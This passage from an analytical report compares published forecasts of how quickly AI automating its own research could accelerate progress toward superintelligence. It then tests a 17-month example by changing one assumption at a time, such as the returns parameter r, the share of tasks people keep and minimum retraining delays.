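| Forecast | Start and end | Result | What people do | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | About 1 year | Provide the scale; AI soon replaces them | Very large progress multipliers |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | From full automation of AI research | 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in 1 year | Nothing | Initial jump, r and the limits of software |
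| METR survey, 2025 | Threefold acceleration for 2 years before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Each forecaster decides | Forecasters' judgement |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated coder to superintelligence | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 | Choose experiments until AI has better taste | How fast AI's taste improves |
| Clark, May 2026 | Present to AI research without people | Over 60% by end of 2028 | Supply radical new ideas | Engineering produces most progress |
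| Naam, September 2026 | Present feedback loop | No explosion unless the loop is 5–10 times as strong | Help keep up the pace, along with other resources | Progress keeps getting harder |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Present to superintelligence | Within 1 year on a naive extrapolation | Work about ten times as fast | Acceleration compounds |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Present to superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Do the research with AI until then | METR's estimate is right and nobody slows down |

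### Changing one assumption at a time

The 17-month example gives a rough way to compare the assumptions. Three years of progress at today's pace is eight doublings of algorithmic efficiency (A). If AI does all the research, r is 1.39, and staff and chips stay fixed, those doublings take about 17 months. Each row below changes one assumption in this example. The rows in which people keep some tasks also assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks, that people work only on their own tasks, and that AI labour grows in proportion to A.

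| Change to the example | Months for three years' progress |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| People keep 5% of tasks, elasticity 0.5 | 18 |
| People keep 20% of tasks, elasticity 0.5 | 34 |
| People keep 20% of tasks, elasticity 0.3 | 59 |
| No doubling can take less than three months | 26 |
| r is 0.8 | 98 |
| Labour and experiment compute matter equally | 86 |
| Research is ten times as fast from the first day | 1.7 |

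Some rows come out above 36 months because today's pace depends on companies hiring people and buying chips, which the example rules out.

Of the four assumptions about tasks, substitution, r and delays, r changes the speed most. Counting experiment compute has nearly as large an effect, because it reduces what extra labour can achieve. The size of the initial jump also matters, even when r is below 1, so Davidson and Houlden's forecast needs estimates of both.

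A minimum delay between generations of models matters most once progress is fast. Lifland and colleagues found in August that allowing for the time it takes to retrain models made very fast takeoffs less likely.

The start of takeoff depends mainly on how quickly people's remaining share of the work shrinks. According to Anthropic's August figure, people still did or closely supervised 74 per cent of the company's research and development. That share would fall to 5 per cent around the end of 2027 if it halved every four months, or in spring 2029 if it halved every eight. The last few tasks could take much longer to automate.

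Longer trends can give an even wider range. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the arrival of the automated coder in the AI Futures Model could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one parameter, which controls whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete is easier than the last. METR's own model leaves out this parameter and treats coding and research taste as one skill, so it forecasts when automation will arrive but not how fast takeoff will be.

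The choice of start point can also hide an acceleration that has already begun. In the example, three years of progress takes 18 months when humans still do 5 per cent of the tasks, almost as fast as when they do none. A forecaster who waited for AI to do every task would date the start of takeoff after much of it had happened.
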